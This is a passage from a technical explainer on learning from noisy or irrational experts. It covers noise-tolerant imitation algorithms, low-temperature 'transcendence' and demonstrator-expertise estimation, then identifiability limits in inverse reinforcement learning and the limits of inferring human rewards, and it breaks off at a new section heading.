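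The driver errs as often as before, but an error no longer spoils the rest of the run, because it is only a wrong answer that the learner doesn't have to act on. Sriraman and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare the noisy expert's answers with those of a noisy version of the learner, in the states the learner reaches. If these answers are close, the learner's runs are close to the clean expert's, and the factor that converts one distance into the other is $(1+\eta\kappa)/(1-\eta)^2$. For a deterministic expert with 5% noise, this is about 1.2, however long the runs are.

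Their algorithm, NAIL, works as follows:

1. Give every candidate policy the same weight.
2. Drive one run. In each state, choose an action using the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities.
3. Ask the noisy expert what it would do in each state of that run.
4. Multiply each candidate's weight by the probability that its noisy version gives to those answers, raised to the power 1/H.
5. Repeat from step 2. At the end, return the policy from a randomly chosen round.

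If the learner accounts for noise, one wrong answer doesn't eliminate the true policy. Suppose the candidates for a single decision are "always left" and "always right", with equal starting weights, and noise picks a side at random 20% of the time. Each candidate then produces its intended answer 90% of the time. The answers left, left, right multiply the weight of "always left" by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 and the weight of "always right" by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, so "always left" ends up with 90% of the weight.

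After n rounds, NAIL's average squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert is at most of order

$$\frac{H}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

NAIL's bound is polynomial in H but can still be large. With 1,000 candidates, 5% noise, a deterministic clean expert and a target distance of 0.1, the offline bound is about 13,000 demonstrations for 100-step runs, while NAIL's is about 8 million rounds (leaving out constants in both). NAIL's bound becomes the smaller of the two at around 260 steps. Some dependence on H is unavoidable for stochastic clean experts in general, though Sriraman and colleagues' lower bound for online learning is smaller than NAIL's guarantee by about a factor of H.

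This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that a student can need more data when it trains on its own responses. Their student must match the teacher it queries, whereas the learner here must match a better version of its teacher.

### Rare actions that noise can hide

Noise can make rare deliberate behaviour hard to detect, even when the learner can ask questions. Suppose a driver either never stops on purpose or does so 1% of the time. Without noise, 299 encounters are enough to tell which, with 95% confidence. If the driver instead chooses at random among left, right and stop in 10% of encounters, accidental stops occur 3.3% of the time, and deliberate stops, if there are any, raise the total to 4.2%. Telling these two rates apart with the same confidence takes about 4,800 encounters. Asking the driver is no better than watching, because the answers contain the same noise.

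In the formulas, κ measures this. It is the ratio of the noise distribution's probability for an action to the combined probability the two policies give it, counting only actions that at least one policy takes. Here the noise distribution gives stopping a probability of 1/3 and the policies together give it 0.01, so κ is about 33.

### When nobody knows the noise

In practice a learner rarely knows η or ν. Sriraman and colleagues show that it can manage without them under three assumptions:

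- The clean expert is deterministic.
- In any state, the noise distribution gives no single action a probability above ρ.
- The noise level η is at most α, where α(1 + ρ) < 1.

Together these guarantee that the clean action is the expert's most frequent one. The expert takes it with probability at least 1 − α and takes any other action with probability at most αρ, which is smaller. For example, if typing errors are spread evenly over 1,000 possible characters and the noise level is 99%, the right character appears only about 1% of the time, but still ten times as often as any other.

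Under the assumptions, a driver who goes left 90% of the time intends always to go left. The same assumptions would lead to the same conclusion about a driver who goes left 60% of the time and right 39%, even if that driver means to do both. The conclusion depends mostly on assuming that the intended behaviour is deterministic, which the demonstrations can't confirm.

The algorithm for this case, NAILGUN, always takes the action with the most weight behind it. After each run it multiplies a candidate's weight by

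$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\rho}}$$

for every answer that the candidate matches. With α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, r is about 6.3.

The proof bounds the expected number of runs that contain a mistake. When NAILGUN takes a wrong action, candidates that disagree with the clean policy in that state must hold at least half of the weight, since otherwise the clean action would have won. The expert gives the clean answer more often than any other, so on average these candidates lose weight relative to the clean policy. Each run with a mistake therefore shrinks the false candidates' relative weight by a constant factor on average. With 1,000 candidates and the values above, the expected number of runs with any mistake is at most 24, regardless of the length or number of runs. The bound on the number of rounds needed doesn't grow with H.

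### Two experiments with noisy teachers

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on language models, using versions of NAIL that train a neural network by gradient descent. They compared these with behaviour cloning and with standard on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and learns from a teacher model's feedback on each token. NAIL and standard distillation are both online methods, but during training the student always picks its most likely token in NAIL, while in standard distillation it samples tokens at random from its own probabilities.

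One task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7), writing down the running total at each step. The teacher was a small model that did this almost perfectly. In the noisy condition, 20% of the teacher's digits were replaced with random ones, and every digit after the first wrong total was random too, so only about 0.3% of the solutions were free of errors. Both versions of NAIL still reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and standard distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million solutions. Without the added noise, cloning learned fastest.

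Standard distillation is also an online method, so its failure shows that querying the teacher isn't enough by itself. The student's random sampling produced wrong totals, after which the teacher answered at random. This rule is a deliberate worst case that makes sampling especially harmful. A real teacher might notice the mistake and help. In some milder conditions, with shorter sums or less noise, cloning even benefited from a little noise, perhaps because the learner saw some states that a clean teacher never reaches.

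The other task was GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The teacher was a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was a version about a quarter of that size. The noise came from the teacher's temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 1, a model samples from the probabilities it has learned. At temperature 4, a token that was 10,000 times as likely as another becomes only ten times as likely. Because there are thousands of unlikely tokens, the text soon turns to gibberish. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4.

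With the teacher at temperature 1, all the online methods did much better than cloning, and the best reached about 40%. With the teacher at temperature 4, cloning and standard distillation ended at zero, below the 9.09% that the student had scored before any training. NAIL improved on that starting score, though it stayed far below the results with the better teacher. Sriraman and colleagues report this improvement for only one of their two versions in the main text, but for both in an appendix. A student can therefore learn something from a teacher that never gets a right answer. Raising the temperature doesn't change which token is most likely, so the teacher's probabilities are still a good guide at each step, even though its complete solutions are useless. But the student here was too small to copy the teacher exactly, and temperature isn't quite the kind of noise the theorems assume,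 so the result supports the mechanism more than the formulas.

Querying a teacher throughout training takes a lot of computation, so some developers store its feedback once and reuse it. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that the teacher's errors then persist through training. The paper's method first trains the student on problems the teacher solved, and records how this changes the probability of each token in the student's attempts at problems the teacher failed. Attempts whose tokens became more likely then get more weight. This raised scores in mathematics and programming by up to 2.7 percentage points over the unweighted method. The weighting requires knowing which problems the teacher solved.

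### Taking the most frequent action

If the clean action is the most frequent one, a much simpler remedy is to clone the expert and then always take the action with the highest probability under the clone. For a language model, this means setting the temperature to nearly zero.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) shows that a learner that always takes the most likely action under its cloned policy can outperform every expert it learned from. Ordinary cloning can't do this in the paper's setting, where every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any question. The clone's policy is the average of the experts' policies, so its reward is the average of theirs, which is at most the best expert's. Taking the most likely action instead amounts to a vote among the experts. If five experts are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent,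 the majority is right 68% of the time.

Models trained to predict human moves in Lichess chess games have outplayed the people they learned from. When the training data included only players rated up to 1000 or only players rated up to 1300, the models played at a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero. At temperature 1, they did not surpass those players. The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. The low temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often choose sensible moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

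A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. In common positions, the stronger group's moves were indeed less varied. With only three models to compare, their explanation is plausible but not established. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

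The correct answer is easiest to recover when experts' errors are spread over many different wrong answers. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a model on text by 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew 20% of a set of invented facts and had false beliefs about the rest. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the correct answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones.

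Voting amplifies an error that most people make. If 60% of the drivers in a town roll through a particular stop sign, a cloner does so 60% of the time, but a learner that takes the most frequent action does so every time. Voting also removes deliberate variation. For the driver at the obstacle, it removes every pass on the right along with the stop.

Abreu and colleagues describe a way around shared errors that works when experts write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and right 20% of the time about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If both write equally about both subjects, a clone is also right 60% of the time. If each supplies 90% of the text on their own subject, the clone is right 92% of the time on both, even at temperature 1. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, such a clone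 can outperform both only if each tends to write more where they are the better of the two. In their simulations, experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could together train a nearly perfect model, provided there were enough of them and they mostly kept to what they knew. The method does not help when people write mostly about the subjects they understand least.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

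Another approach is to work out whose demonstrations to trust. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, present a method called ILEED, which needs to know who gave each demonstration but not how good anyone is. It assumes that in state s, demonstrator i follows the ideal policy with probability $\rho_i(s)$ and otherwise chooses evenly among all the actions:

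$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

ILEED uses the noisy-expert model with uniform noise and a different noise level for each person and state. Each state has a list of numbers for how much it requires various skills, and each demonstrator has a list for how good they are at those skills. ILEED multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and converts the sum x into an expertise level between 0 and 1 with the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$. It fits the ideal policy and both sets of lists together by maximum likelihood.

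Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three states, three actions and two demonstrators:

| State | Skills needed | Ideal policy | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 | Cloning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 2 | A and B | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

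Behavioural cloning averages the two demonstrators' policies. ILEED recovers the ideal policy in all three states by inferring that demonstrator 1 is good at skill A and demonstrator 2 at skill B.

State 1 alone would not be enough for this, because its record also fits an ideal policy that always takes the first action, with expertise levels of 0.7 and 0.1 for the two demonstrators. State 2 rules that out. Nobody takes the first action there, so neither demonstrator can be choosing at random, and both must have an expertise level of essentially 1 there. State 2 involves both skills, so demonstrator 1 must be near-perfect at one of them. It can't be skill B, because demonstrator 2's choices in state 3 are more decisive than demonstrator 1's, and adding uniform noise only makes a policy less decisive. Demonstrator 1 must therefore be near-perfect at skill A, so the ideal policy in state 1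 is the one demonstrator 1 follows.

The general condition for identifiability has the same form. The skills that each state needs must be a combination of those that other states need, so that changing a demonstrator's expertise in one state requires changing it in others. The ideal policy is then identifiable if no alternative set of expertise levels fits every demonstrator at once. Such a fit is less likely to occur by accident as the number of demonstrators grows. If the states' skill lists are all independent, the ambiguity remains. The result also assumes that the learner already knows which skills each state needs, that every demonstrator visits every state, and that the noise is uniform.

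In most of their experiments, Beliaev and colleagues gave each demonstrator a single expertise level for all states, because using a separate level for each state didn't improve the results. The single-level version doesn't meet the condition, since a flatter ideal policy combined with more skilful demonstrators can fit the data equally well. However, a learner that takes the most likely action does the same thing under either explanation, because uniform noise never changes which action is most likely.

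ILEED did better than the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings. On a task where a robot arm places a square nut on a rod, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across different mixtures of human demonstrators, compared with 61.6% for the strongest cloning method. With all the demonstrations included, the two tied at 78%. Some gains in simulation were much larger. In one simulation with three tasks and three demonstrators, each expert at one task and almost random at the others, ILEED scored 0.70, the best demonstrator 0.44 and cloning 0.10. When all three demonstrators were good at all three tasks, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94. On chess endgames, its estimates of players' expertise rose with their ratings, which it was not given.

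ILEED treats every departure from one ideal policy as a lack of skill. If nine drivers always pass an obstacle on the left and a tenth always passes on the right, the method will rate the tenth as little better than random, even if both sides are equally good.

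## Inferring the expert's goals from the variation in its actions

People often choose better options more frequently than worse ones without always choosing the best. A driver who passes an obstacle on the left 60% of the time and on the right 39% of the time may be choosing this way, rather than falling short of some ideal driver. If so, the frequencies are evidence of how much the driver values each option.

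Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour. Economists have long done something similar, which they call revealed preference. The main attraction is that goals carry over to new situations better than habits do. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, want to predict how people will act when their environment changes, which they can't do with a copied policy. For example, a learner that knows why the driver prefers one side can plan for a road the driver has never seen.

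How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its use. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a wrong reward is good enough for someone who only wants to imitate the expert, as long as it leads to the right behaviour, but not for someone trying to find out what the expert wants.

### From frequencies to values

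An expert who always takes the best action reveals only which action is best. A driver who always passes on the left, for example, would do so whether it was slightly better than the alternatives or vastly better.

The usual model for an expert who varies is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. As before, Q(s, a) is the expert's expected total reward after taking action a in state s, except that later rewards now count for less. The model assumes that

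$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The number β measures how reliably the expert picks better actions. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows the expert comes close to always choosing the best. The same formula describes an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, if Q also counts the future bonuses. (Without such a bonus, no reward makes a 60/40 split the only best policy.)

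Dividing one action's probability by another's removes the sum, which leaves

$$Q(\text{left}) - Q(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.60}{0.39} = \frac{0.43}{\beta} \qquad\qquad Q(\text{left}) - Q(\text{stop}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.60}{0.01} = \frac{4.1}{\beta}$$

So under this model, the driver slightly prefers going left to going right, and strongly prefers either to stopping. If the driver had always gone left, we could not have inferred how strong these preferences were.

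These figures assume that the frequencies are known exactly. If the expert went left in 60 of 100 encounters, went right in 39 and stopped in one, the 95% range for the first gap is roughly 0.03/β to 0.83/β. The second gap is even less certain because its estimate depends on a single stop.

If the driver never stops in 100 encounters, the record gives only a lower bound on how bad the driver considers stopping. By the rule of three, the driver stops at most about 3% of the time, so stopping is worse than passing on the left by at least ln(0.61/0.03)/β, or about 3.0/β. Ten times as many encounters without a stop would raise this bound by only 2.3/β, and the record still would not show whether the driver considers stopping a nuisance or a catastrophe.

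Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that a learner can sometimes infer the reward exactly from a noisy expert when it would learn nothing about it from a perfectly rational one. For example, suppose passing on the right is worth 0, and passing on the left is worth 0.1, 0.2 or any other tenth up to 1. A perfectly rational driver goes left in all ten cases. A noisily rational driver with β = 1 goes left 52.5% of the time if left is worth 0.1, 55.0% if it is worth 0.2 and 73.1% if it is worth 1, so the exact frequency identifies the value. But telling 0.1 from 0.2 with 95% confidence takes more than 4,000 choices.

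### What the exact frequencies leave open

Even a learner that knows the expert's whole policy can't separate β from the size of the rewards, because only their product appears in the formula. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves the policy unchanged. Often this doesn't matter, since a learner that maximises the inferred reward will do the same thing at either scale. But it does matter when the learner has to weigh one person's wishes against another's, because two drivers with the same 60/39 split may care about the choice to very different degrees.

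A wrong guess at β is also a mild error if β is the same everywhere. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a rescaled reward and finds that the expert's apparent shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so small mismatches cost little. (The paper's theory excludes deterministic experts, since it relies on the expert's randomness to identify the reward.)

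The problem is more serious if β varies. Suppose the driver chooses less carefully at night, so the split between left and right becomes more even. A learner that assumes a constant β will conclude that the driver cares less about the choice at night. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that methods for learning rewards from human feedback usually treat β as fixed, and proposes lowering it for comparisons that a bias has probably distorted, so that those comparisons have less influence on the learned reward.

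The driver may also have a habit of going left that has nothing to do with reward. The log of the odds is then β times the difference in value, plus a term for the habit, and 0.43 could be any mixture of the two. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version for people choosing between pairs of options. For any rewards, and any amount of attention that people pay to them, some set of default tendencies will reproduce the observed choices exactly. Collecting more choices of the same kind or using a larger model can't reveal which combination is correct.

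### Separating present rewards from future ones

Q is the sum of the immediate reward and later rewards, and we can infer only differences in this total from behaviour. Suppose that passing an obstacle on the left leads to a quiet street, passing on the right leads to a busy one, and the run ends there. With β = 1, the driver's preference of 0.43 for the left might come from liking that side of the obstacle or from liking the quiet street. If roadworks then sent both lanes into the same street, a driver who liked the left side would still choose it in 61% of passes, while a driver who liked the quiet street would choose the left in 50%.

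Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much freedom this leaves. Let γ be the discount factor, by which the expert multiplies a reward for each step of delay, and let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability of moving to state s′. Assign any number v(s) to each state. Then the reward

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces precisely the observed policy. With 50 states and 3 actions there are 150 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 100 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so 50 remain free. Moving reward between present and future in this way is known as reward shaping. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods settle the question without mentioning it, by tacitly assuming that the expert cares only about immediate rewards.

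A second expert with the same tastes but a different discount factor can resolve the ambiguity. Let d be the immediate advantage of passing on the left and f the advantage of the quiet street. One driver has a discount factor of 0.9 and a gap of 0.43. Another has a discount factor of 0.5 and chooses the left in 56.7% of passes, which gives a gap of 0.27. Then

$$d + 0.9f = 0.43 \qquad\qquad d + 0.5f = 0.27$$

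so f = 0.4 and d = 0.07, and most of the preference comes from the street.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the two experts share a reward function and their situations are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

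has no solution in which both w and w̃ vary from state to state. (The tildes mark the second expert's discount factor and environment.) In other words, the two experts' behaviour must not leave room for the same hidden shift between present and future. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant, and adding a constant to every reward never affects behaviour.

That condition is awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a count of independent equations. Two experts have 2|S| unknown state values between them, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if their policies give 2|S| − 1 independent equations. The test extends to three or more experts. When two experts share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, identifying the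 reward requires different actions to lead to sufficiently different next states.

One expert can be enough if the run has a fixed end. As the end approaches, the driver has less future to consider, so the same person's choices at different times can replace the choices of several experts. For this to work, Cao and colleagues require a reward that doesn't change over time, a known reward at the end, access to every state, and enough variety in where the available actions lead. If the effect of each action is certain, the driver can wait at the starting point, and every state is within d steps of it, a run of d + 1 steps is long enough.

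Rolland and colleagues prove that some rewards cannot be inferred from any number of experts when the state includes something that evolves independently of the expert's actions, such as the weather. A driver may love sunshine, but a reward for every sunny day doesn't change any of the driver's choices. Missing this reward matters only when someone can choose the weather, for instance by deciding where to live.

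These theorems assume that the learner knows β, the discount factors, the transition probabilities and the exact policies. Real estimates contain errors, which the equations can magnify. In the street example, solving for f multiplies any error in the difference between the two gaps by 2.5. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it would multiply the error by 100.

A researcher usually doesn't know what the expert believes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that different combinations of reward, beliefs and discount factor can produce the same policy. If the reward is obvious, as when a player who is serving wants to win the game, behaviour can reveal beliefs. Some predictions about changed circumstances are reliable even when the full combination is unknown, so a reward that hasn't been identified can still be safe to use for some purposes.

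### Separating goals from irrationality

All of the above takes for granted that the expert is trying to get reward and mostly succeeding. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. A driver who always passes on the left could have any of these combinations:

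| Planner | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Chooses sensibly | Getting past is good |
| Chooses as badly as possible | Getting past is bad |
| Passes on the left whatever the reward | Nothing matters |
| Takes whatever pays most immediately | 1 for passing on the left, 0 for anything else |

Every reward function fits the driver's observed behaviour, because some planner would turn it into that behaviour. Watching the driver in more environments doesn't help, because a strange enough planner can do this in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does for the driver, its regret (the reward lost compared with acting perfectly) is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function.

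The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and argue that it picks out the wrong ones:

1. Running a planner on a reward gives the policy. A program for any matching pair therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
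2. The last two rows of the table need little more than a description of the policy. They are therefore among the simplest pairs.
3. A sensible account of a human being has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this takes a lot of extra information, so the sensible account is more complex.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the second row, adds almost nothing to the length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what people want from its exact opposite.

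The third step is the weakest. A sensible account of a person may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate that person's behaviour. For example, the shortest description of a strong chess player's moves may well be "wants to win, and searches ahead in this way" rather than a list of moves. The argument also seems to count against relying on simplicity in physics, since one could describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a law that lists everything that ever happens. Yet physicists rely on simplicity with some success.

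But this reply doesn't address the fourth step. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest, its reverse is only a few symbols longer, and both predict the same behaviour. We can predict what the driver will do without knowing which pair is right, but we need to know in order to help the driver.

We can rule out the reversed pair by assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want. The noisily rational model does this by making β positive. With β = −1, the driver's frequencies would imply that passing on the left is 0.43 worse than passing on the right. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and infer that people must share some of them because we routinely agree about what others want. They seem right that behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions, but their argument doesn't show that we need many of them.

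*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the goal is already known and training a model to map behaviour directly to rewards. This avoids having to assume how people plan, but it still assumes that they plan the same way on tasks where their goal is unknown.

Even a perfectly rational person's actions can leave their goals ambiguous. Suppose one shopper thinks there is a 50% chance that prawns can suffer, and another is certain that they can but cares half as much about their suffering. Both will buy the same food. If a scientist then proves that prawns suffer, only the first shopper will change what they buy. Before the proof, the only sign of this difference might be that the first shopper reads articles about prawns.

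### Irrational experts can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a learner can often infer a biased expert's goals more easily than a rational expert's, provided it knows the bias. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as noisy choice, optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control. In 20 small random environments, the learner knew exactly how the simulated person planned and had to work out which of 64 reward functions the person had. For every kind of irrationality except one based on loss aversion, the reward was easier to infer at some strength of the bias than from a rational person.

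Rational people with different goals may do the same thing. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars whether or not the driver cared about speed. A short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake if the driver cared a lot about speed, and merged if not. The table shows how much the learner could infer about which of four rewards the driver had. A value of 1.39 would mean certainty.

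| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained about the reward |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 0.004 |

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they give demonstrations. That seems unwise on a real road, and the advantage depends entirely on having the right model of the bias. When the learner assumed noisy rationality for people with other biases, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because they haven't considered the larger one further away, but a learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the two rewards are about equally good.

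However, an approximate model was often enough. In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, as did a learner that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. All of these people were simulated, because a real person's true reward function is unknown and so can't be used to check the learner's answer.

### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

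Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model of the expert can still produce a badly wrong reward. For any record of continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct a person who is arbitrarily close to the learner's model in KL divergence but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is artificial because the person's probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the record, such as a steering angle of 3.217 degrees.

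Their positive result excludes such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as the reward for an option rises, a person who has come to prefer it doesn't go back to preferring something else. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c} \times \text{the average KL divergence between the person and the model}$$

where c measures how sharply the likelihood of the data falls as the parameters move away from their best values. Improving the model therefore improves the guarantee. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with simulated biases and with people playing a game of landing a spacecraft, though they also give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

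A model that predicts behaviour almost correctly can still lead to large errors in the inferred values. Suppose β = 1, passing on the left is worth 0.23 more to the expert than passing on the right, and habit adds another 0.20 to the log odds of passing on the left. Given the true values, a learner that leaves out the habit would predict that 56% of passes are on the left. The actual figure is 61%, so the KL divergence is only 0.005. But if the same learner infers the values from behaviour, it estimates the difference in value as 0.43, almost twice the true difference, because it counts the effect of habit as part of the value.

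Checking the model's predictions on further records wouldn't expose this mistake, because the wrong reward reproduces the frequencies perfectly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about economics, where a model with wrong assumptions can fit perfectly and still mispredict what people will do after a change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward, though it may not be the person's own.

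In an Alignment Forum essay, Steinhardt and Evans show what happens when a learner's model leaves out procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper she cares about, and puts it off until the last day. A learner that assumes she is noisily rational becomes very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the paper, since a rational person would write it at once or never. When she finally writes it, the learner infers that her behaviour was mostly noise and returns to roughly its initial guess. A learner that allows that she may give too much weight to the present never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

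Long plans make such errors harder to notice. In another of their examples, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days, and may predict better than a system that infers the right goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong.

The expert may also be learning. A driver new to a town takes slow roads because they don't know the faster ones. Noisy rationality with a fixed β doesn't describe this, because it implies that the driver will always be equally erratic. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead assumes that the expert acts on estimates of the reward whose average error shrinks towards zero over time, which makes later choices better evidence of the expert's goals than early ones.

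Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far a person may depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. They doubt that anyone will ever have a model of human behaviour without such departures. (A learner that only needs to give one acceptable answer can avoid the problem, because the weighted-voting method for learning from correct demonstrations uses no model of how the expert chooses.)

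### When an unseen action may be forbidden

Suppose the driver could get round the obstacle by driving over the grass verge, but never does. The frequencies alone show only that the driver finds the verge less attractive than the alternatives by at least some amount. To conclude that the driver regards it as forbidden, the learner needs a reason to expect that the driver would have used it if it were permitted.

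Under the noisily rational model, the driver would use the verge with some probability q if it were allowed. The chance of never seeing the driver use it in n independent encounters is then $(1-q)^n$ if it is allowed, and 1 if it is forbidden. The table uses ten encounters and even starting odds that the verge is forbidden, with the values of the other actions inferred from how often the driver chooses them.

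| What the learner knows about the verge | q | Chance of never seeing it used if allowed | Probability that it is forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Otherwise as good as passing on the left | 37.5% | 0.9% | 99% |
| Otherwise as bad as stopping | 1.0% | 91% | 52% |
| Bollards blocked it every time | 0 | 100% | 50% |

An action the expert never takes is good evidence of a prohibition only if it would have benefited the expert and the expert had the chance to take it. The learner must know about the benefit from another source, because it can't learn the value of driving on the verge from a driver who never does it. The expert must also have known about the option, because a driver who thinks the verge is too soft to drive on avoids it just as consistently as one who thinks driving on it is wrong.

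"Forbidden" here means only that something outweighs the known benefit. It could be the law, concern for the grass or fear of scratching the car. The reason would matter in an emergency, but we can't tell which it is from ten encounters with an ordinary obstacle.

The most dangerous mistake is to assume that the expert had an option that wasn't available. Steinhardt and Evans warn that if a learner wrongly treats an action as available to a person, it may infer that the person places a high value on not taking it. Skalse and Abate report that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that misjudging a person's options can sometimes have catastrophic effects. The same reasoning limits what a machine can infer from the absence of machine-only actions in human records, since no human had the chance to refuse them.

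### Showing and doing

Everything so far assumes that the expert is just trying to do the task. But an expert who knows that a learner is watching may choose actions to communicate something. For example, a driving instructor who prefers to pass an obstacle on the left when driving alone might pass once on each side to teach that both are acceptable. A learner that applies the noisily rational model will then infer that the two sides are equally good, which is not what the instructor prefers.

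Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, model the difference. An observer who assumes that the expert is just doing the task uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward R given a demonstration j. A teacher anticipates this, and chooses demonstrations that make the right reward stand out:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observer}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

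Here α measures how strongly the teacher favours the most informative demonstrations. The model explains why {2, 18, 202} illustrates "even numbers" better than {2, 2, 2}, even though random sampling with replacement is equally likely to produce either.

Experiments tested the model with people moving through a grid. In one experiment, participants had to reach one of three goals, and some were told to show a partner which one it was. For two of the goals, one route made the destination clearer. Participants who were showing took that route in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were only doing the task. In another experiment, coloured tiles could be safe or carry a penalty. Participants who were showing took detours to step on safe colours, and revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

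A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which treated everyone as just doing the task, learned the tile values more accurately from the people who were showing the task. This is encouraging, but the researchers had ruled out positive rewards for coloured tiles. Without that restriction, an algorithm might have inferred a positive reward for safe tiles when someone circled on them.

An expert's omissions are also stronger evidence when the expert is teaching. Suppose an instructor would demonstrate a safe option in 80% of lessons, while an ordinary driver would use it on 5% of drives. If the learner starts from even odds, the option's absence from one lesson raises the probability that it is unsafe to 83%, while its absence from one ordinary drive raises it only to 51%. A learner that mistakes ordinary driving for a lesson will therefore infer prohibitions that the driver never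 meant to convey.

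## Judging whether an imitator of human behaviour is safe to rely on

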